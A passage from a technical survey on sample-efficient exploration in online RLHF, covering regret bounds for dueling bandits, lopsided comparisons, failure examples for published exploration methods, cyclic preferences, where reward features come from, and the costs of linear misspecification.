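| Lower bound | 51,000 | 410,000 |

The second algorithm's advantage shrinks as responses get longer. With 4,096 features and this vocabulary, it disappears at about 380 tokens, where $\log K$ reaches $d$ and the second bound also becomes $d\sqrt T$. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound by Li and colleagues (2024) showing that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $d$ and $T$ if the set of responses is rich enough.

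These figures are far below $10^{96}$ but still large for human feedback. They are worst-case figures, and a real problem can be easier. If the responses differ mostly in a few directions, the widths add up to less than the lemma's upper bound.

A learner can also stop asking for labels once it knows enough. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, assume that the best response to a prompt has a reward at least $\Delta$ higher than any response that isn't equally good. For linear rewards, they obtain regret of order $d^2/\Delta$ with order $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels in total, however many rounds there are.

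The APPO algorithm draws a random response as a baseline and computes every other response's optimistic lead over it. It picks the response with the largest optimistic lead and checks the width of the pair. If the width is below a threshold, the learner shows the pair without requesting a label, because the label would add little information. Otherwise it replaces the chosen response with a sample from its current policy, requests a label, and makes responses with large optimistic leads more probable. If the threshold is zero, the learner requests a label every round and the regret is again of order $d\sqrt T$. This regret includes only the chosen response, not the random baseline.

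Sekhari and colleagues (2023) had also bounded the number of labels, but their regret bound grew with the number of responses. APPO removes that dependence, apart from logarithms, but relies on the assumption about $\Delta$, the smallest nonzero gap over all prompts and responses. With 512 features, the bound is about 26 million labels when $\Delta = 0.1$ and 2.6 billion when $\Delta = 0.01$. Near-ties are common in text, and they make $\Delta$ small. If removing a comma from the best answer lowers its reward by 0.0001, $\Delta$ is at most 0.0001, even though nobody would mind getting the slightly worse answer. $\Delta$ must also be known in advance to set APPO's threshold.

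### The search over all responses

In every round, APPO has to find

$$\arg\max_{y}\; \hat\theta^{\top}\big(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big) + \rho_t\,\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\|_{G_t^{-1}},$$

where $y'$ is the baseline, ignoring a cap on the total. (The symbol $\rho_t$ stands for that algorithm's own multiplier.) The maximum is over all responses. Maximum-Informative-Pair needs even more, because it checks each response against every other, which for the 20-token responses means more than $10^{187}$ pairs.

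The linear assumption gives no fast way to find the response with the highest estimated reward, because the reward is linear in the features but the features can depend on the tokens in any way. If the feature vectors filled a simple shape such as a ball, a short formula would give the vector with the highest estimated reward. But the learner has to produce text, so even with a good direction in feature space, it still has to find a response whose features lie far in that direction.

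In an extreme case, one response has the feature vector $(1,0)$, all the others have $(0,0)$, and the learner knows that $\theta = (1,0)$ but not which response is the good one. If it can only compute the features of one response at a time, it must still check half of the $10^{94}$ responses on average to find the good one.

Linearity reduces both the feedback and the memory needed from exponential to about $d^2$. For 4,096 features, the learner stores a matrix of about 17 million entries. Computation is still exponential if the learner searches every possible response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, criticise several earlier exploration methods because their guarantees depend on an optimisation that nobody can carry out on a language model. The papers proposing those methods often used heuristic versions in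 their experiments. Practical systems usually sample a limited number of responses from a model and choose among those, which works only if the model produces good ones.

### Lopsided comparisons

The factor $1/\kappa$ adds another exponential to the regret bound, this one in the range of the rewards rather than the length of the responses. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is largest when two responses are evenly matched and shrinks roughly as $e^{-|z|}$ as the gap $z$ between their rewards grows.

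| Reward gap | Better response wins | Slope of the sigmoid | Worse response wins once in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 2 duels |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 4 duels |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 21 duels |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 149 duels |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 duels |

When the slope is small, a large change in reward barely changes annotators' choices. The worse response wins once in 22,000 duels when the reward gap is 10 and once in 60,000 when it is 11. After a thousand duels, the learner would most likely have seen the better response win every time in either case, so it could not tell the two gaps apart.

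Large gaps are plausible. Chen and colleagues give the example of questions with one correct solution, where almost every annotator prefers the right answer to a wrong one. If gaps can reach 10, $1/\kappa$ is about 22,000. The regret is proportional to $1/\kappa$, so the number of rounds grows with $1/\kappa^2$, and the 26 million rounds for 512 features become about $10^{16}$.

Much of this inefficiency comes from choosing uninformative opponents. Suppose two responses have rewards of 8 and 10, and the learner tests each against a weak one with a reward of 0. The weak response loses to the first about 2,980 times in 2,981 and to the second about 22,000 times in 22,001, so the learner can hardly tell from these duels which of the two is better. If it compares them directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen duels are enough to identify it.

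Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also favour close pairs, for a related reason. Their learner has a fixed pool of pairs and must predict the winner of each. If the confidence interval for a pair's reward gap is wide but lies well away from zero, the winner is already clear and the pair needs no more labels. A label is more useful for a pair whose interval is narrower but includes zero. Standard experimental designs consider only the interval's width, so they can use labels on pairs that are already decided.

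**Improving the opponent.** SE-POPO, the method Chen and colleagues propose, runs in intervals. Within an interval, one response in each duel comes from the model in training and the other from a fixed opponent model. When the interval ends, the trained model becomes the next opponent, so the opponents improve along with the learner.

SE-POPO also changes the exploration bonus to favor responses that might have a high win rate against the current opponent, whereas earlier methods favored responses that might have a high reward. Win rates can be estimated directly from annotators' choices, without dividing by the slope. The proof then converts win rates back to rewards. If a response's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. This factor grows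 linearly with the range instead of exponentially, and the total number of samples is polynomial in the range. Xie and colleagues (2024) had asked whether polynomial dependence was possible and suspected that it might not be.

**Using the local slope.** The standard proof for linear rewards treats every duel as if it were as uninformative as the most lopsided duel possible. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) uses a second matrix that weights each duel in proportion to its own local slope. Close duels then count much more than lopsided ones, and the radius of the corresponding ellipsoid no longer contains $1/\kappa$.

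Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to reward functions that need not be linear. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, first fits a reward function $r_1$ to the data and picks the response $a$ that it ranks highest. It then searches for an opponent $b$ and an alternative reward function $r$ that still fits the data reasonably well, choosing them together to maximise

$$2r(x,b) - r_1(x,b) - 2r(x,a).$$

Up to a term that doesn't depend on $b$ or $r$, this equals $b$'s reward under $r_1$ plus twice the difference between the two functions' values for the reward gap between $a$ and $b$. The opponent is therefore a response that has a high reward under $r_1$ and whose true reward might be higher.

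The analysis solves the problem of the slope by counting the regret of both responses. If both are nearly optimal, their rewards are nearly equal, so the slope is near its maximum of 0.25. If the regret counted only $a$, the learner could keep its regret low while comparing $a$ with much worse responses, and it would learn almost nothing from those comparisons.

With linear rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the regret of SI-CDB is at most of order

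$$d\sqrt{BT} + \frac{d^2B^2}{\sigma'(2B)^2},$$

where $\sigma'(2B)$ is the slope at the largest possible gap. The part that grows with $\sqrt T$ depends only on $\sqrt B$. The exponential survives in the second part, which grows at most logarithmically with $T$.

For realistic numbers of rounds, however, the second part dominates. With 512 features and $B = 5$, so that gaps can reach 10, the second part is about $3\times10^{15}$. The bound then guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about $3\times10^{16}$ rounds, no fewer than the older bound requires. The first part alone would require only about 130 million. The new bound is better for stricter targets, such as an average of 0.001, which takes about $3\times10^{18}$ rounds instead of $10^{20}$. These are upper bounds with constants dropped, and the algorithm may well do much better than its guarantee. But the theorem removes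 the exponential only from the long-run growth of regret, and not from the number of labels a company would need to start with. It also assumes that each round's joint search over responses and reward functions is exact.

### Optimism about the wrong pair

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs problems with just three responses on which published exploration methods fail for a time exponential in the reward range. The exponential dependence is therefore not only a weakness of the proofs.

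The first example concerns VPO, an algorithm by Cen and colleagues (2025). VPO draws both responses from its current policy. When it fits the rewards, it adds a bonus for reward functions under which some policy would do much better than a fixed reference point. It needs this point, which Li and Yan call the calibration policy, because comparisons show only differences in reward.

Let response 0 have a reward of 1, and let responses 1 and 2 have a reward of 0. The base model makes all three equally likely, and the calibration policy always produces response 0. The first duel leaves out response 0 with probability 4/9. If it does, the data contain nothing about response 0's reward, so the bonus alone determines the estimate. The bonus grows with the other responses' lead over response 0, so the fit gives response 0 the lowest possible reward and one of the others the highest. The new policy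 then almost never produces response 0, so the next duel is very likely to leave it out too, and the same thing happens again.

The learner is uncertain how responses 1 and 2 compare with response 0, but its policy makes it compare them with each other. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 0.16, the policy stays worse than the best one by at least 0.5 for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learner considers possible and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 11,000 rounds. With $\beta = 0.02$, which Li and Yan report as roughly the best value for InstructGPT, it is more than $10^{21}$.

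An obvious repair, drawing one of the two responses from the reference point itself, can go wrong. Li and Yan view two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, as drawing one response from the base model. In their second example, responses 0, 1 and 2 have rewards of 0, 10 and 8. The base model gives response 0 with probability 0.998 and each of the others with probability 0.001. Almost every duel is against response 0, which loses to both of the others, so the learner doesn't find out which of them is better. With probability at least 1/64, the policy stays measurably worse than the best one for 1,000 rounds. If the base model produced responses 1 and 2 even less often, this could last up to about 11,000 rounds for rewards in this range.

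Li and Yan's own method moves the reference point. In each round, it compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and it measures the bonus from the current policy. The opponents improve as the policy does, much as in SE-POPO. The regret is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, multiplied by a polynomial in the reward range and the number of responses, and by a factor that measures how badly the base model fits human preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 0.52, so the regret grows slightly faster than $\sqrt T$. Li and Yan conjecture that any bound without exponential factors must grow somewhat faster than $\sqrt T$.

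A bound that is polynomial in the number of responses is useful for three responses but not for text, because the number of responses grows exponentially with their length. Without a KL penalty, the bound contains the square of that number. With constants dropped and $r_{\max}=1$, it guarantees average regret below 0.1 only after about $10^{14}$ rounds for the toy model with 1,000 responses, and after more than $10^{370}$ for the 20-token responses. Li and Yan expect that a sharper analysis could improve this dependence. But their theorem covers a single situation with no prompts and no features, so it can't use similarities between responses. Their bound is exponential in response length but not in the reward range, while Saha and Gopalan's is exponential in the reward range but not in length.

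### Preferences that run in a circle

All these results assume that each response has a reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model that keeps the features and drops the reward:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x) = \mu\big(\phi(x,y)^{\top}\,\Theta\,\phi(x,y')\big).$$

The function $\mu$ can be the sigmoid. The unknown is now a $d\times d$ matrix $\Theta$ instead of a vector. It must be skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns changes the sign of every entry. This guarantees that the two responses' chances of winning add up to 1.

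Two features are enough for a circle. Place the feature vectors of three responses, A, B and C, at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and let

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product inside $\mu$ is then twice the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. With 120 degrees between neighbours, the product is about 1.73, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 85% of the time. Linear rewards are a special case of this model. If every feature vector has an extra entry fixed at 1, we can choose $\Theta$ so that the product equals $\theta^{\top}(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'))$.

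In such a circle, no response is best. The learner instead aims for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that on average beats or ties with every other. Liu and colleagues start from this more general target. In the example, giving each of the three responses a third of the time is an equilibrium. Lee and colleagues add a penalty to this game that keeps the policy stable, as the KL penalty does in ordinary alignment, and they measure regret by how badly the learner's policy does against its strongest opponent.

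The paper analyses two simple methods, Greedy Sampling and Explore-Then-Commit. Greedy Sampling plays the equilibrium of the current estimate of $\Theta$ in every round, without an exploration bonus. Its regret is at most of order $d^2\sqrt T$, and with a strong enough penalty it grows only as $d^4(\log T)^2$. Both bounds also depend on how well the available responses cover the directions of the feature space. Explore-Then-Commit gathers data in the first rounds and then uses one policy for the rest. Its bounds contain the rank of $\Theta$ in place of $d$, so it benefits when the rank is low, which means that a few underlying patterns account for all the preferences. However, its bounds worsen faster than those of Greedy Sampling when coverage is poor.

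The extra generality requires many more rounds. Ignoring coverage, regret of $d^2\sqrt T$ means that bringing average regret below 0.1 takes $100\,d^4$ rounds. For 512 features, this is about 7 trillion, compared with 26 million for linear rewards. The search is also harder, because the learner has to find an equilibrium between policies over all possible responses instead of the single highest-scoring response.

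## Where the feature vectors come from and what happens when linearity fails

The theorems for linear rewards take the feature map $\phi$ as given, but a developer has to build it from a neural network. A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token it reads and revises it layer by layer. In models that generate text, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A 100-token response has 100 hidden states in the last layer, each perhaps 4,096 numbers long, and the developer has to reduce them to one vector.

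### Four sources of features

The simplest feature vector for a response is the hidden state of its last token, the only hidden state that can depend on the whole response. But the network learned to compute this state to predict the next token, so it may not summarize the response's quality well.

Another choice is to average over all the response's tokens, as DEPO does, the method in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). DEPO runs the text through a frozen copy of the language model, averages the last layer's hidden states over the response, and multiplies the result by a fixed random matrix that shortens it to $d$ numbers. The shortening takes little computation but loses information, so a reward that is exactly linear in the 4,096 averaged numbers is usually only approximately linear in a random 512-number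 summary of them.

A developer can also use a separate sentence encoder, a network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The encoder conveniently stays the same while the language model changes. But a correct and an incorrect solution to the same equation are close in meaning, even though their rewards are very different.

The last option is to take the layer just below the output of a reward model. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write the standard reward model as

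$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y),$$

where $h$ is the last token's hidden state in the final layer and $w$ holds the weights of the output layer. Because this network has already trained on preferences, its features are more likely to separate good answers from bad ones.

### Frozen features and moving features

If the developer freezes the network and trains only $w$, the reward model is exactly the linear reward, with $\phi = h$ and $\theta = w$. Training it on comparisons is the same logistic fit that Maximum-Informative-Pair performs in every round. The regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$ then applies if the annotators' true rewards are linear in these features.

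Developers usually train the whole network, so $\phi$ changes with every update. The matrix $G_t$, which records how well past duels have tested each direction, no longer matches the current features. In the kettle example, its second entry was 400 because annotators had compared responses that differed in small talk. If training turned the second feature into a measure of politeness, the learner would have a narrow confidence interval for the effect of politeness, which no duel had tested.

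Recomputing the matrix with the new network corrects the records, but the proof still fails. The proof requires features that don't depend on the random errors in the labels, and the network's features depend on those errors because it was trained on the labels.

Puri and Prakash's experiments show how far features can move. They fine-tuned two open reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer in each pair labeled as the better one. Before fine-tuning, the model based on Llama-3.1-8B preferred the sound answer in all 799 test pairs, which covered eight kinds of advice. After fine-tuning on the medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 88% of the test pairs.

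This reversal came mostly from changes in the features. The output layer $w$ rotated by less than half a degree, although it was free to move, while the typical angle between the feature vectors of a sound answer and a harmful one fell from 27.6° to 3.5°. A learner that tracked only $\theta$ would have detected almost no change, even though the model's preferences had reversed.

In a control run, both answers in each training pair were sound, and the more polite one was labeled as preferred. The angle between sound and harmful answers still shrank to about 4°, but the model kept preferring the sound answer in about 90% of the test pairs. Features can therefore change a lot even when the model mostly keeps its preference for sound answers. Puri and Prakash caution that $w$ may have stayed still because of their learning rate and single pass through the data. Both reward models also come from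 the same developer.

The theory behind *NeuralUCB*, the algorithm in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019), covers networks trained in full. It relies on the fact that a very wide network trained close to its starting weights behaves like a linear model. The features of that model are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, and they stay nearly fixed during training. The large movements that Puri and Prakash measured are hard to reconcile with this linear approximation. The theory also has one feature per weight, which would make $d$ several billion, so its regret bound uses a different measure of dimension.

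### Effective dimension

A vector of 4,096 numbers can vary mostly along a few directions. If every response's features lay on one line, for example, the learner would have to estimate only one number. The effective dimension measures this. A common formula, which appears in *Online SuBmodular + SuPermodular (BP) Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2022), is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}.$$

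Here $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of $G_t$, one for each of $d$ perpendicular directions. Each is the sum of the squared feature differences along its direction in past duels. The learner adds a small positive constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $G_t$ to keep the estimate stable. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its eigenvalue is large and as nearly 0 if the features barely differ along it.

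Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the 4,096 directions fall into three groups.

| Number of directions | Eigenvalue of each | Each counts as | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 90 | 100 | 0.99 | 89 |
| 3,996 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40 |

The effective dimension is about 139.

The saving may shrink as more duels are collected. With 100 times as many duels of the same kind, every eigenvalue is 100 times larger, each of the 3,996 weak directions counts as one half, and the effective dimension rises to about 2,100. It stays low only if the weak eigenvalues are zero or shrink fast enough from one direction to the next. *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits* (2026) therefore derives different bounds for spectra that shrink polynomially and exponentially. If the 3,996 eigenvalues were exactly zero, the effective dimension could never exceed 100, as *Finite-Time Analysis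 of Kernelised Contextual Bandits* (2013) points out for data confined to a subspace. The $100\,d^2$ rule would then give 1 million rounds instead of 1.7 billion.

DEPO's exploration bonus adapts to the spectrum in a similar way. In its theory, the bonus grows with the square root of the logarithm of a determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues. Leaving out the other terms, that root is about 23 for the spectrum in the table, and would be about 117 if the same total variation were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions. The learner therefore explores much less when the features are concentrated. But DEPO's regret analysis also assumes that the sampled pairs differ by at least some minimum amount in every direction on average, and that minimum is close to zero for the same spectra that make the effective dimension small.

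Effective dimension does not help in the worst case. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that NeuralUCB's regret bound can grow in proportion to $T$, and a bound that large does not guarantee that the algorithm learns anything.

Effective dimension describes how the features vary, but annotators can care about a feature that varies little, because it can still decide which answer is right. Suppose two responses differ by only 0.01 in a direction with little variation, and that difference changes the reward by 1. The true $\theta$ must then have a weight of 100 in that direction. *Finite-Time Analysis of Kernelised Contextual Bandits* gives a regret bound that grows with the length of $\theta$ when the learner doesn't know that length in advance.

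The spectrum can also change during training. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, track a related quantity, the effective rank of a response's hidden states. It uses the same formula as the branching factor, with each direction's share of the total variation in place of a token's probability. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the effective rank rose for a Qwen model and fell for a Llama model. Measuring the dimension once before training is therefore enough only if the features come from a frozen network.

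### Almost linear is not enough

A learner could simply ignore the 3,996 weak directions and fit a reward to the other 100. If the true reward depends even slightly on what it ignored, the linear model is then misspecified:

$$r(x,y) = \langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle + \Delta(x,y), \qquad |\Delta(x,y)|\le\varepsilon.$$

The misspecification $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the best linear approximation. An error of 0.01 in the model can reduce the learner's reward by more than 0.01.

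Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that learning to make decisions in sequence can still require exponentially many attempts when the features predict future reward almost linearly. In their problems, a linear function of the $d$ features predicts future reward with an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 20 steps, 4,096 features and total rewards between 0 and 1, that error is about 0.07, ignoring constants. The learner still needs a number of attempts exponential in $H$, even if it knows exactly how each action changes the situation, as it would when each action appends a token to a language model's response.

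*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapted the argument to bandits, where the construction is short enough to follow in full.

If one of $k$ responses has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, a learner with exact feedback never has to try a response twice, but it still needs $(k+1)/2$ tries on average to find the good one.

Next, give the responses feature vectors of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular. Only 4,096 vectors can be exactly perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, but there is room for many more if they may overlap a little. Two random directions in that space typically have an inner product of about 1/64. Lattimore and colleagues use a lemma that guarantees $k$ vectors with inner products no larger than $\varepsilon$ whenever

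$$d \ge \frac{8\ln k}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this allows $k = e^{32}$, or about 79 trillion responses.

Let $\theta$ be the feature vector of the good response. The linear model gives that response a reward of 1, because the inner product of a unit vector with itself is 1, and gives every other response a reward between −0.25 and 0.25. The true rewards are 1 for the good response and 0 for the others, so the linear model is never wrong by more than 0.25.

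If the rewards were exactly linear, the learner could work out $\theta$ from 4,096 suitable tries, because each bad response would return a small number, such as 0.03 or −0.11. With the misspecification, every bad response returns 0 instead, so the learner has to try about 39 trillion responses on average, even though it knows all the features and knows that the linear model is accurate to within 0.25.

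The same construction gives a lower bound for other targets. The table shows how many tries a learner needs to come within a given distance of the best reward on the hardest set of 4,096 features.

| Allowed shortfall from the best response | Tries needed, at least |
|---|---|
| $2\varepsilon$ | $2\times10^{55}$ |
| $3\varepsilon$ | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |
| $4\varepsilon$ | $4\times10^{13}$ |
| $6\varepsilon$ | 750,000 |
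| $10\varepsilon$ | 84 |

The bound describes the worst set of features, and some sets cause no difficulty. If all features were zero, every reward would be within $\varepsilon$ of zero, so any response would be within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. But the hard sets aren't contrived. Lattimore and colleagues note that randomly chosen directions produce one with reasonable probability, and Du and colleagues make a similar point about their own construction.

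### The price of the square root of $d$

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a positive result. For any set of features, about $4d\ln\ln d$ tries are enough to find a response whose shortfall is at most about

$$2\varepsilon\big(1+\sqrt{2d}\big).$$

For 4,096 features, that means about 35,000 tries and a shortfall of $183\varepsilon$. For 512 features, it means about 3,800 tries and $66\varepsilon$.

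The learner first chooses a small set of responses whose features are spread as widely as possible. It tries each one, fits $\theta$ by least squares, and picks the response with the highest predicted reward. The prediction for any other response is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, so the errors in those rewards add up.

In the kettle example, response D has features $(2,0)$, which equal A's features plus half the difference between B's and C's. The learner predicts D's reward as A's plus half of B's minus half of C's. If each of these three rewards can deviate from the linear model by 0.1, the prediction can be off by $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2$. D's own deviation can add up to another 0.1. With $d$ features and well-chosen responses, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $\sqrt{2d}$, which explains the square root.

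The known method for choosing responses well needs little feedback, but it has to examine the features of every response, which is infeasible with $10^{94}$ responses.

Noise and repeated rounds don't remove the $\sqrt d$. The regret of Lattimore and colleagues' bandit algorithm over $T$ rounds with $K$ responses is of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + \varepsilon\, T\sqrt d,$$

up to logarithms. The second part grows in proportion to $T$, so the guaranteed average regret never falls below about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that floor is 0.23 for 512 features and 0.64 for 4,096. The earlier estimates of how many rounds bring average regret below 0.1 assumed that $\varepsilon$ was zero. With an error of 0.01, this bound would not guarantee 0.1 after any number of rounds.

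Adding features can therefore raise the floor or lower it. Moving from 512 to 4,096 features multiplies $\sqrt d$ by 2.8, so it lowers the floor only if it also reduces $\varepsilon$ by a factor of more than 2.8.

Misspecification is harder to handle when the prompt changes every round. The algorithm eliminates responses in stages, which works for one fixed set but is hard to adapt to a new set each round. Optimistic algorithms handle new sets easily, but Lattimore and colleagues show that the standard one can fail under misspecification. Their correction requires the learner to know $\varepsilon$. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) lists several later algorithms that can handle misspecified features.

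Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem. If the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error after $n$ examples is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$, with no factor multiplying $\varepsilon$. A bandit learner has a harder task because it searches for the response with the highest predicted reward, and the prediction may be most wrong there. In the construction with 79 trillion responses, a model that predicts 0 for everything has an almost perfect average score but is useless for finding the good response. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will behave once a search algorithm starts to optimise it.

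### A wrong digit or a missing "not"

The theorems do not determine how large $\varepsilon$ is for real text. It could be large, because a tiny edit can reverse the value of an answer. "It is not safe to drink alcohol with these tablets" becomes dangerous advice without the "not". A worked solution that ends in 408 instead of 407 is wrong, even if the first 99 tokens are good.

Suppose the solution has 100 tokens and the wrong digit is the last one. The first 99 hidden states are identical in the two versions because they can't depend on later tokens. The two averages therefore differ by only a hundredth of the difference between the final hidden states. If those states are 5 units apart, the averages are 0.05 apart.

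A linear reward can still separate the two versions, but only with large weights. If their features are 0.05 apart, a reward gap of 1 requires a $\theta$ of length at least 20. In DEPO's theory, no two responses' features are more than 1 apart, so a $\theta$ of length 20 allows reward gaps of up to 20. The factor $1/\kappa$ in the confidence width then rises to about 485 million.

If the learner instead limits $\theta$ to a length of 5, the predicted rewards of the two versions differ by at most 0.25. The true rewards differ by 1, so the linear model must have an error of at least 0.375 on one of them. The guarantee of $183\varepsilon$ is then more than 68, which is meaningless for rewards between 0 and 1.

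An early edit can be easier to detect. If "not" is the third token, all the later hidden states can depend on it, so their average may change a lot, depending on the network. Averaging hidden states is therefore less crude than averaging fixed word vectors, but it dilutes late errors the most. Using the last token's hidden state avoids this dilution, though that state must still contain the relevant fact in a form that a weighted sum can use.

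Puri and Prakash's test pairs offer some evidence on subtle errors. The two answers in each pair are similar in length and amount of hedging but differ in whether the advice is sound. In one training example, a person with $11,000 of credit-card debt asks whether to join an employer's pension scheme. The harmful answer contains the false claim that a month's interest on the debt exceeds a year of employer contributions. The monthly interest is about $200, and the yearly contributions are worth several thousand dollars.

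In the original Llama-based reward model, sound and harmful answers were 28.8° apart with averaging and 27.6° apart with the last token. In the Qwen-based model, they were 17.9° apart with averaging and 31.3° apart with the last token. Averaging therefore doesn't always erase such differences. But these answers differ in many words, so the angles don't show what would happen if only one digit differed. Part of each angle also comes from wording differences that don't affect the reward.

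A feature vector may also miss some kinds of quality altogether. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models' internal representations on six tasks, each for a different dimension of preference, and finds that the models often do poorly at capturing several dimensions at once. If the features are frozen, collecting more labels can't fix such a gap. Training the whole network might fix it, but the fixed-feature theorem would no longer apply.

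### Low rank in a model's own predictions

Language models' predictions provide more hopeful evidence. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) build a large table for each model. Each row is the beginning of a text, called a history. Each column pairs a possible continuation, called a future, with one token that might come next. The entry is the token's logit, which is the logarithm of its probability after that history and future, minus the average log probability over the vocabulary.

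If the table has rank $d$, then $d$ numbers per history are enough to reproduce all its entries. The table for a single next token has low rank because the model's last layer computes each history's entries from one hidden state. This argument does not apply to longer futures, where the rank could in principle grow exponentially with length.

Golowich and colleagues tested five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo, Llama and Gemma. For the main measurements, they took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia text and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They also used scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages.

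The table's singular values measure how much each successive direction contributes. The $i$-th value is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so the results don't give a single rank. For OLMo-7b, $\alpha$ is about 0.536, just above the critical value of 0.5. The sum of the squared singular values stays finite only when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. A fixed rank then achieves a given relative error however big the table becomes, whereas below 0.5 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an $\alpha$ of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

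Golowich and colleagues also used this structure to generate continuations that drew on a prompt's content, by combining a model's predictions for unrelated prompts and even for scrambled nonsense.

Still, 0.536 is close to the threshold. In an infinite table with exactly this decay, raising the rank a thousandfold would reduce the relative error by only about 22%. Golowich and colleagues also report that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows, so extrapolating from 10,000 histories to all possible ones is risky.

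A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), proves that a learner can produce a close copy of any model with approximately low logit rank, using polynomially many queries and polynomial computation. In each query, the learner submits any text it chooses and receives the model's logits for the next token. Part of the proof uses the same argument that bounds the sum of the widths in a linear bandit.

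The theorem requires the approximation error to shrink as a large power of $1/d$. In the paper's measurements on OLMo2-1b, the error shrank as about $d^{-0.1}$, so halving it requires a rank about 1,000 times larger. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this difference. The theorem shows that the assumption is useful, but current models don't satisfy it in the form the theorem requires.

These results are not evidence that human preferences are linear in a model's embeddings. Every number in the table is one of the model's own predictions, so the table would be the same for two groups of annotators with opposite tastes. The learner in the follow-up paper also gets much more information than a human comparison provides, because each query returns a precise number for every token in the vocabulary instead of one noisy bit.

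The closest link is the formula behind DPO, which expresses the reward through the ratio of the ideal aligned model's probabilities to the base model's. If both models had low logit rank, the reward might have some of that structure too. But the annotators' rewards define the ideal model, so its low rank is again an assumption about human preferences, which measurements on existing models can't confirm.

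## Finding a good response: what the base model must already cover

Linear rewards reduce the feedback a learner needs, but the learner must still search over every possible response. Sampling from a language model can avoid this search, because the model produces plausible text. The learner can draw several responses and keep the best, provided good ones appear often enough among the samples. If they almost never appear, the search is exponential again.

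### Drawing responses instead of listing them

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi study a learner that can sample responses but can't list them. Each sample gives it one response and that response's feature vector, and it has no information about the features of responses it hasn't sampled.

The paper calls this access a sampling oracle, where an oracle is a subroutine whose inner workings the analysis ignores. A *weak* oracle draws only from the base model. A *strong* oracle also lets the learner pick any vector $\theta$ and draw from the policy

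$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big).$$

This is a linear softmax policy. It is the tilted policy that solves the KL-penalised objective, with a linear reward in place of $r(x,y)$, so the best policy has this form if the true reward is linear. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the base model.

The framework counts two costs separately. $T_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the number of responses for which the learner requests a reward, and $T_{\mathrm{comp}}$ is the number of responses it draws. If it draws 1,000 responses and asks a person about two of them, it adds 1,000 to the second count and 2 to the first. The learner's goal is a policy whose penalised reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall, not the misspecification.)

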